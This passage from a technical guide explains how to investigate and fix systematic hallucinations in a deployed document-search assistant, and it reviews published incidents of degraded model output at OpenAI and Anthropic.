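The investigator tests whether the detector has changed by rerunning it on stored answers from the reference period. If it flags more of them than it did originally, the detector has changed. The investigator tests for a change in traffic by checking the reweighted flag rate, which stays level if only the mix of question types has changed.

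Duplicate traffic can look like a systematic fault. For example, a customer's script may send one question 200 times, or 30 people on a training course may ask the same question within an hour. The investigator should count separate users as well as answers.

A change in traffic can also expose an old fault. For example, a product launch may bring new users to a feature whose manual page has always been wrong. The change in traffic triggers the alarm, but the errors still share a cause that someone can fix. The investigation should therefore continue if the reviewers have confirmed an unusual number of errors.

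### Replaying the questions

The investigator now sends each flagged question to the assistant again, perhaps ten times. A systematic fault usually produces the same false claim in most replays. If the hallucinations are random, the claim changes or the answer is often correct. If the assistant invents a different wrong setting every time, it probably lacks the information it needs, which can also be a systematic fault.

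The replay has to use the exact original prompt, including the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the earlier conversation. Simhi and colleagues found that an error can disappear when the surrounding text changes, so an investigator who pastes only the question into a new chat could easily mistake a systematic fault for a random error.

Some settings make a random error look systematic. A cache can return the same stored answer each time a question is replayed, so replays must bypass it. At a temperature of zero, the model nearly always chooses the most likely next word, so it may repeat an answer that would change if the question were worded slightly differently. Replaying a few paraphrases of the question shows whether the error depends on the exact wording.

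The investigator should also replay some unflagged questions from the same area. Flagged questions are a selected group, because the assistant has already answered each of them wrong at least once. If it gets a question wrong half the time, a single replay will give a correct answer half the time, even though nothing has changed.

### Testing for concentration

Six of the 9 confirmed errors name `export.retry_disable`. Suppose that in the reference period, no single name accounted for more than 2% of errors. If each of the 9 errors had an independent 2% chance of containing this name, the probability that 6 or more would contain it is

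P = Σ C(9, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98⁹⁻ᵏ, for k = 6 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors out of 9. The first term is 84 × 0.02⁶ × 0.98³, and the others add almost nothing. The result is about 5.1 × 10⁻⁹, or 5 in a billion.

This overstates the evidence, because the investigator chose the name after seeing it repeat. Six errors with any other name in common would have looked just as suspicious. The correction adds up the probabilities for every name that could have repeated. There may be thousands of such names, but their shares can't add up to more than 100%, so at most 50 of them can have a share of 2%. The total is largest in that case, because rarer names are far less likely to appear six times. The corrected probability is therefore at most

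50 × 5.1 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁷

or about 1 in 4 million. If the team ran a search of this size every day in all 20 areas, the chance of at least one such result in a year would still be only about 0.2%. The exact baseline matters little here. With a limit of 5% instead of 2%, the corrected probability would be about 1 in 43,000.

The assumption of independence matters much more. Repeated errors in one conversation provide little more evidence than a single error, so the table counts each conversation once. It assumes that the other three errors each came from a separate conversation.

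| Conversations behind the six errors | Result to test | Probability for this name | Corrected for choosing the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 of 9 | 5 in a billion | 1 in 4 million |
| 3 | 3 of 6 | 1 in 6,500 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 2 of 5 | 0.4% | 19% |
| 1 | 1 of 4 | 8% | No evidence |

Cases from separate users are not always independent either. The users may have read the same blog post, or a cache may have given them all the same stored answer. If the cache is the cause, deleting the stored answer ends the problem, and the model may not need repair.

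A sudden rise in how often people ask one question can have a similar effect. The 2% limit describes errors across all questions, but a model may give the same false name whenever it gets one question wrong. If many people suddenly ask that question, the name will repeat even though the assistant hasn't changed. The errors are systematic, but a search for a recent fault would find nothing. The investigator can check whether the same question produced the same name before the alarm.

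Errors can also concentrate on a topic, a product version or a time of day. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, describe such groups with two numbers:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

Suppose the assistant gets 50 of the area's 500 daily questions wrong. Retries account for 50 of the questions and 40 of the errors, so the retry group has a coverage of 80% and an error ratio of 4. Treating the whole area as the group raises coverage to 100%, but the error ratio falls to 0.11, which is too low to narrow the search. A useful group needs both high coverage and a high error ratio.

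It may be rare for a group to have both a high error ratio and a large share of the model's errors. Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by curriculum standard and looked for standards with an error ratio of at least 0.5. They found five for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which together covered 37.6% of its errors, and one for GPT-4o, which covered 11.2%. They left out one standard on which accuracy was zero, so the errors were somewhat more concentrated than these figures suggest. Still, an investigator shouldn't expect one group to explain every error.

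### Grouping errors by content

A person can sort 9 errors in a few minutes, and software can help when there are hundreds. Matching exact names is the most reliable way to start, but it can't group errors that make the same claim in different words, such as "no restart needed" and "changes apply at once".

One automatic method is clustering, which turns each error into an embedding and groups nearby embeddings. Another is to have a language model read the errors and describe what they have in common. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) tested both on 297 errors from 12 datasets that people had already explained and grouped. A language model first explained what was wrong with each answer, then went through the explanations in turn, adding each to an existing group or starting a new one.

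GPT-4o explained about two thirds of the errors correctly, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters explained 31%. The grouping was much less accurate. Chirkova and colleagues measured it with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree no more than chance. Compared with the human groups, GPT-4o's scored 0.14, and those from k-means, a standard clustering method, scored 0.05. GPT-4o scored 0.73 on artificial errors, which a model had written by rephrasing a fixed list of problems. As with groundedness detectors, results on artificial errors are a poor guide to results on real ones.

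Several groupings of the same errors can be reasonable, so the low score doesn't mean that the groups were useless. But the models also missed causes that an investigator would want to find. In one case, the software had cut an answer off at its length limit, and GPT-4o reported only that the answer was incomplete, which was true but would lead an investigator to check the model instead of the length setting. For assistants that search documents, the share of correct explanations ranged from 78% on questions about university courses to 19% on questions from a lifestyle forum.

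Stringham and colleagues compared how well different methods recovered known failure patterns. A judge model rated each match from 1 to 5, and a 4 usually meant the description was detailed enough to use. Giving GPT-4o all the errors and asking what they had in common scored about 3.6 on average, though the paper describes the results as close to 4. A method that clustered embeddings first never scored above 3.25. The ratings don't measure how many false patterns each method proposed, which an investigator also needs to know.

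Broad error categories can look accurate without helping to find a cause. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) had a model sort about 7,000 errors into 17 categories, such as "Computation Error" and "Factual Error". The categories covered 95.2% of the errors, and a judge model preferred the assigned category 92% of the time. But the judge chose between that category and one other picked at random, so guessing would have scored 50%. A false setting name and a false claim about restarts could both count as factual errors, even if one came from the model and the other from the manual. Such categories are more useful for comparing two versions of an assistant, since a jump in one category shows which errors to examine.

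### Plausible groups in noise

A model asked to find a pattern will often report one that isn't there. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) asked five models to explain the regularity in series of numbers. For random series, an answer counted as correct if it gave a rule that fit the numbers or said that they were random. The models were correct 26.8% of the time on average, ranging from 0% for Llama 3.3 to 52% for o3. The prompt encouraged the mistake by asking for "the regularity", and newer models may do better. A prompt that asks a model to group errors should at least allow the answer that the errors have nothing in common.

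Human reviewers can also see a coherent theme in a sample from a random group. Miller and Alexander (2024) warn of this in *Human-interpretable clustering of short-text using large language models*, so they included randomly assigned groups for comparison. An investigator can do the same by mixing a few random groups of errors with the real ones and asking a colleague to name them all. If the colleague names the random groups just as confidently, the names are not evidence of a shared cause.

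A stronger check is to find the pattern in one half of the errors and test it on the other half. This works best if the pattern is described precisely enough for a program to check. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for misleading patterns in the data used to train text classifiers, has a model write each proposed pattern as a true-or-false test in code. For an assistant, such a test might be "the answer contains `export.retry_disable`" or "the context is longer than 20,000 characters". The program then counts how often the test is true for errors and for correct answers, so nobody has to judge which answers fit the pattern.

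Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automate this check for two versions of a model. Both versions answer the same prompts. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes how they differ. A second language model then uses the description to guess which version wrote each answer to a new set of prompts. The description passes only if the guesses are better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

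In one test, the researchers gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas, and the method identified each persona in all four runs. In another, they compared a model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, the software wrote 135 descriptions of differences between the two models. None passed testing, so an investigator who hadn't tested them would have had 135 false leads. On prompts about people and other named subjects, about 10 of 50 descriptions passed, so the prompts have to cover the area where the fault lies.

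The method costs about $0.09 per description, which is affordable after an alarm. But a persona changes nearly every answer, while the fault in the example affects 8% of answers in one area, so the method would probably miss the fault unless the investigator used only questions about retries. Pope and colleagues also point out that a description can pass without accurately explaining the cause.

### Comparing the onset with the log of changes

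A fault usually begins before the date of the alarm. A simple CUSUM estimate of the start is the day after the sum was last at zero. In the example, the sum was last at zero on day 4, so the estimate is day 5, which is correct. If the fault is a false name, the investigator can also search all stored answers for its first appearance.

A systematic fault often starts suddenly after a change to the model, the instructions, the index or the detector. If the team released the change to only some users at first, the errors should appear only among those users. Random errors have no clear starting date and occur among users with and without the change.

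In a system that changes often, an alarm will often follow a change by coincidence. If a team makes three changes a week at random times, there is a 35% chance that at least one of them falls in the 24 hours before any given moment. An unlogged change can also be responsible, such as an update by the model's provider, a new blog post or a change in the customer's product.

Operators can test a suspected change by undoing it in a copy of the system and replaying the questions. For example, if 20 flagged questions produce the false name 17 times on the current system, 16 times with the previous model, 17 times with the previous instructions, and once with the previous index, the new index is almost certainly the cause. Operators need to undo one change at a time, because undoing them all at once would remove the error without showing which change caused it.

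### From pattern to likely cause

The table lists common patterns for the three signals, with a check for each. These pairings are inferred from how such systems work, so they are starting points for an investigation. The log questions in "Measuring departure from the supplied context" help determine whether a fault is in the search, the prompt or the model.

| Signal | Pattern | Likely cause | Check |
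|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | One repeated false name | A document that contains the name, or a false association in the model | Search the retrieved documents and the users' questions for the name |
| Lookup | Many different false names in one area | Pages missing from the index | Count the pages for that area before and after the last update |
| Contradictions | Confined to one software version | Search results that mix pages from two releases, or instructions in that version that conflict with the manual | Compare the page versions, then replay with the previous instructions |
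| Contradictions | A sudden fall in disagreement | A false page that every answer now follows, or a cache | Bypass the cache and check the repeated claim against the product |
| Groundedness | Unsupported claims after an index update | Lost pages, badly split pages or wrong search results | Run the same searches on the old and new indexes |
| Groundedness | Errors rising with context length | Software that cuts off the text, or a model that overlooks part of it | Compare the text before and after assembly, then shorten it and replay |

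The last pattern can also come from the detector, because detectors become less accurate on long contexts. The investigator should have people check some of the long cases before attributing the pattern to the assistant.

### Choosing a response

The response should match the harm and the strength of the evidence. If the assistant gives a false setting name that only produces an error message, the team can take a day to find the cause. If it recommends a command that deletes data, the team should block the answer and warn users immediately, even with only two confirmed cases.

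| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block the name | One false name, even if the cause is unknown | The model may invent another name |
| Restore the old index | Replays show that the new index causes the errors | The assistant loses new and corrected pages |
| Roll back the model, instructions or software | The errors disappear on replay with the old version | Faults that the new version fixed will return |
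| Warn users | People may have acted on false answers | The team needs a correct answer to give them |
| Add a regression test | The team can reproduce the error | It covers only similar questions |

The team should copy the evidence before changing anything, because restoring an old index can destroy the only copy of the faulty one. CoSAI's framework recommends this step for security incidents, and it is equally important here. The framework also recommends deciding in advance who has the authority to disable a feature or roll it back.

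Blocking a name can remove a large share of errors. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) tested simple text filters on the output of several models. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote code in MLIR, a language used inside compilers, one filter for three operations that don't exist matched 35.0% of its errors. The best three filters caught 51.7%, but all 20 together caught only about 74%, so filters can't replace a repair. A filter also has to let through correct answers that say the setting doesn't exist, and the software should log whatever the filter blocks.

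To find which users to warn, the team can search the stored answers for the false name. About 280 users would have received it from day 5 to day 11. The team can also add a regression test, which is a fixed question run before every release with a rule for which answers pass. The test could ask how to turn off retries in five different wordings and fail if any answer recommends a setting that isn't on the product's list. Testing only for `export.retry_disable` would miss a new false name.

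### Verifying the fix

The team should first confirm that it can still reproduce the error on a copy of the faulty system, then replay the same questions on the repaired one. If neither system produces the error, the replay does not show whether the repair worked. The test should also include questions the assistant used to answer correctly, since a repair can cause new errors.

Live traffic then shows whether the repair works for real users. If the repair had no effect, about 8% of the area's answers would still contain the false name, and the chance of seeing none in 100 answers would be about 0.02%. If the repair had removed only three quarters of the fault, that chance would be 13%, so 100 clean answers can't rule out a partial repair. With the same partial repair, the chance of seeing no false names in a full day's 500 answers is about 0.004%.

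The team also has to check the area's total hallucination rate, because the assistant may have replaced one false name with several others. A fall in the total may not be due to the repair, since alarms tend to follow unusually bad days and the number of flags will often fall afterwards anyway. If the harm is minor, the team can apply the repair to half the traffic for a day and compare the two halves. With the original fault, about 20 of the 250 answers in the unrepaired half would contain the false name.

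Once the repair holds, the team can reset CUSUM to zero and return the area to normal monitoring. CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring during recovery. For this area, the team could run the detector on all 500 daily answers for a week instead of 25.

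## What monitoring has found in deployed systems

Most of the tests described so far used stored datasets or simulated faults. Evidence from live services comes mainly from researchers who sent fixed questions to commercial models, and from providers that explained a fault after fixing it. Nearly all of this evidence concerns changed or degraded behaviour in general, and hallucination is at most part of that.

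### GPT-4 in 2023

In the spring of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou sent the same questions to its March and June versions. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, and accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%.

The drop in working code came from the format of the answers. The June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, which a chat window uses for display but which stop a program from running, so a product that ran the output directly would have broken. When the researchers removed the extra text, 52% of the March programs and 70% of the June ones passed their tests, so the code itself had improved.

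The result on prime numbers is harder to interpret. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study's first version, objected that all the test numbers were prime. It tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". The revised study also includes composite numbers and still shows the fall in accuracy from 84% to 51%. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. The critique left out every number with a factor below 30, but roughly 95% of composite numbers in the tested range have such a factor, and the March version could identify at least the easiest of these as composite.

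In both tests, the June version called almost every number composite. This is a systematic hallucination in the sense used here, because the model made the same false claim about nearly every prime. The tests revealed it because they used questions with known answers, but asking the June version the same question twice would probably have produced the same answer both times.

The researchers also measured how much answers vary when the model stays the same. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions. Running the March version twice changed 2.8% of answers, and running the June version twice changed 7.0%. These two figures are needed to tell how much of the 27% was due to chance.

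### Detecting that a model has changed

An operator who rents a model from a provider may not know when the provider replaces it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect such changes, using prompts for which the model's most likely first words have nearly equal probability.

A model gives each possible next token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities. If only two tokens are in contention, the probability of the first is

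p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is its lead over the other token and T is the temperature. Suppose the two are tied, so that d = 0 and p = 50%, and a small change to the model raises d to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, p rises to only 51.2%, and confirming that would take more than ten thousand answers. At a temperature of 0.01, p rises to 99.3%, which a handful of answers can reveal. If the first token had led by 2 from the start, the model would have chosen it practically every time both before and after the change, and there would be nothing to detect.

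Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes to a model become undetectable on prompts with one leading token and ever easier to detect on prompts where tokens tie for the lead. Exact ties should almost never occur, but computers round the scores, and a server's calculations vary slightly from run to run. The researchers therefore searched for tied prompts by trial and error, sending very short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeping those that produced more than one first word. They found at least one such prompt for 78% of 131 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider).

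To monitor an endpoint, the software records 50 reference answers to each of up to five tied prompts. It later sends each prompt three more times and calculates the distance between the old and new answers:

distance = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of answer i in the reference set and the new set. If the reference answers split 60 to 40 and all the new answers match the less common one, the distance is 0.6. The researchers counted a persistent change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for equally long.

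Researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found 8 persistent changes. In one, confirmed by a public changelog, the provider Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on January 29. Two more involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 at other providers. Together had redirected requests for that model to a newer version on January 23, so those providers may have made a similar swap. The study gives no cause for the other five, and it doesn't report whether any users had noticed.

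Hourly checks would cost $0.52 per endpoint per year, though the researchers excluded expensive endpoints. At GPT-4.1's prices, they would cost about $2.20. An earlier project, Daily-Bench, ran ordinary benchmarks on five models and stopped after 40 days because of the cost.

The method detects that a model has changed, but it can't show whether the new model is worse because it never tests whether answers are true. Together's replacement was newer and twice as large, so its answers may well have been better. An operator can treat the alarm as a sign of an unlogged model change and then rerun probe prompts that have verified answers.

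The method can also miss changes. If the answers to a prompt used to split 60 to 40 and the model now always gives the more common one, the distance is only 0.4. The false-alarm rate on live endpoints is unknown, because outsiders can't confirm which models stayed the same. In laboratory tests on nine open models with up to 9 billion parameters, where the researchers made the changes themselves, the method had an AUROC of 0.90.

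### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three bugs in the software that runs Anthropic's Claude models made answers worse for some users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives enough detail to reconstruct what happened.

On August 5, the software began sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long ones. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. Users began reporting worse answers early that month, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from ordinary complaints. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread traffic between servers misrouted more requests, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users had a run of bad answers while others had none. About 30% of the people who used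 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one misrouted message.

On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured another group of servers, which then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't fit. An answer to an English question could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The third bug affected how the software ranks candidate tokens before choosing one. The calculation ran across several chips and at two levels of numerical precision, so different steps could identify different tokens as the most likely. Sometimes the most likely token was dropped from the candidates. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In late August it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate ranking step. That step sometimes returned completely wrong results, but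 only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug could also appear or disappear when engineers switched on debugging tools, and a prompt that worked once might fail the next time.

| Bug | Start | First fix | Signal that might have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | August 5 | September 4 | Number of short requests reaching long-context servers |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | September 2 | Unexpected alphabets, code that doesn't parse |
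| Faulty ranking | August 25 or 26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 | Different answers to one prompt on different hardware |

The last column is an inference from how the bugs worked, but Anthropic did add a check for unexpected characters to its release process. This check has the same advantage as counting a false setting name, because the normal count is close to zero in both cases.

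Users noticed the problem first, and Anthropic opened its investigation about three weeks after the first bug appeared. Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding assistant may write a faulty line and correct it after seeing the error message, so a test that scores only the finished program records a success. A monitor that also logged the failed attempts would have collected more evidence of the faults.

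The faults were also hard to see because they affected a small share of requests. If an evaluation normally scores 80% and every misrouted request fails, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the score to about 79.4%. A three-sigma control chart would need roughly 58,000 test questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, and those questions would have to be routed in the same way as users' requests. Anthropic says it will now run evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like this one, which suggests that its earlier tests did not go through the same routing.

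Privacy rules also limited Anthropic engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, so they had few examples from which to reproduce the bugs. Automatic counts of strange characters or syntax errors could have helped without anyone reading the conversations. The engineers didn't have a clear way to connect complaints with the company's recent changes either. When complaints jumped on August 29, they didn't immediately link the increase to that day's traffic change.

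Customers couldn't see which server had answered, but they might have noticed a difference by sending the same questions to Claude through Anthropic and through Google's Vertex AI when misrouting was near its peak. Misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI, and the other two bugs didn't affect outside platforms.

Chauvin and colleagues mention this incident as a reason to monitor providers, but their method suits changes that affect every request and would probably have missed it. With 15 requests a day and 0.8% of traffic misrouted, there is an 89% chance that none of that day's requests reaches a wrong server. Even with 16% misrouted, only two or three would, too few to move the average distance much.

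Anthropic's account describes degraded answers but does not measure false statements. Some of those answers probably contained hallucinations, because a bug that drops the most likely token could turn a correct name into a wrong one, but nobody has published a count.

### Later faults at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had a similar experience with Codex, its coding assistant. Complaints increased around the launch of a new model on September 15, 2025, although the company saw no immediate evidence of a problem in its own use or main product statistics. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), published on October 31, describes a week of full-time investigation that found several small problems and no single large one.

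OpenAI found a bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. It also found that some older hardware gave slightly worse results. Engineers detected this by modelling how the hourly rate of returning users varied with the software version, the time of day, the hardware and other factors, then testing each type of hardware separately. This is monitoring by strata, with users' behaviour as the score. A new feedback command also linked each complaint to the machine that had produced the answer. Like Anthropic's findings, these concern quality in general, and OpenAI gives no hallucination rate.

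The investigation missed a fault in the start-up code of Codex, the program around the model, according to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account by the user johnzfitch. The fault shipped on October 1, 2025. The user reported it 99 days later, on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it the next day.

In spring 2026, users again noticed problems with Claude Code before Anthropic could reproduce them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes.

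| Change | Active | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the assistant less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetful, repetitive behaviour |
| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code |

The deletion bug affected only sessions idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated internal changes made it hard for staff to reproduce. A probe prompt sent in a new session would never have triggered it, so some probes should resume old conversations. The short-answer instruction had passed several weeks of tests. Anthropic found its effect only by removing lines of the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

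Users can monitor their own logs too. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the assistant had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first, and that its reasoning had become shallower, but she did not measure false statements. The symptoms closely matched Anthropic's explanation, though Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims.

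Measurements of visible reasoning can mislead, because the display can change when the model does not. In reply to a user's detailed analysis, a member of the Claude Code team who posts as bcherny explained that a recent setting hid the model's reasoning from the screen without affecting the reasoning itself. A monitor that counted words of visible reasoning would have recorded a sharp drop with that setting on.

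Public trackers are easy to consult but slow to detect small changes. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes one that runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. Its pass rate has to change by about 13.8% to be detectable in one day's results, 4.8% in a week's and 2.3% in four weeks'. The short-answer instruction was active for only four days, so if it lowered the score on these tasks by about 3%, the tracker could not have confirmed the drop before Anthropic reversed the change.

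Providers' status pages can help explain an alarm, but they may be posted too late to replace one. On September 12, 38 days after the first bug appeared, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) announced that the company had identified the causes of that summer's faults. The first notice of OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on October 27, gave no cause and did not specify whether the answers themselves had become worse.

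### Hospitals, customer service and law

Neither these cases nor the studies of particular organisations in earlier sections show a consistency monitor catching a systematic hallucination before users did. In healthcare, Zhou and colleagues worked from stored notes and already knew the date of the update they detected. In customer service, the food-ordering assistant's automatic gate missed defects that human reviewers found. In law, the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca* were discovered in court, and Dahl and colleagues tested models directly instead of monitoring a service.

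Soundslice comes closest, but Holovaty spotted the repeated claim by eye, in log entries from users who had already believed ChatGPT.

This record probably makes monitoring look worse than it is. Companies have little reason to publish a postmortem about a fault they caught within an hour, but angry customers may force them to explain one they missed for a month. For example, Anthropic's postmortem mentions the ranking bug that the company worked around in December 2024 only as background to the later failure. We therefore can't estimate how often monitors succeed from public accounts, but these accounts show that experienced teams with extensive evaluations can miss a fault for weeks.

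Companies that sell monitoring tools may have better evidence from their customers. In the NIST report, Rao and colleagues describe a fast-growing market of commercial and open-source tools, and say that practitioners have repeatedly asked for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. How thoroughly a buyer can check a vendor's claim depends on what the claim is about.

Outsiders can check claims about a detector's accuracy fairly easily if the vendor allows testing, as Yu and colleagues did with Vectara's commercial scorer. A claim that a product caught a fault in a customer's system early is much harder to verify. Checking it requires the dates of the fault's onset, the alarm and the first user complaint, plus the number of false alarms over the same period, and outsiders rarely have the logs that contain these. They also can't verify the figures in providers' postmortems,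 such as Anthropic's 16% or OpenAI's 0.25%. Chen, Zaharia and Zou released their prompts and the models' answers, and such open data allowed critics to rerun the test on prime numbers and find its weakness.

A buyer can still test a tool on a copy of the system. The buyer's team adds a false setting, such as `export.retry_disable`, to one page and replays several weeks of real questions without telling the vendor when the fault begins. The trial shows how long the tool takes to detect that fault, and the weeks before the fault give a rough count of false alarms. A planted setting is easier to catch than most natural errors, so a tool that misses it is unlikely to do better in deployment.
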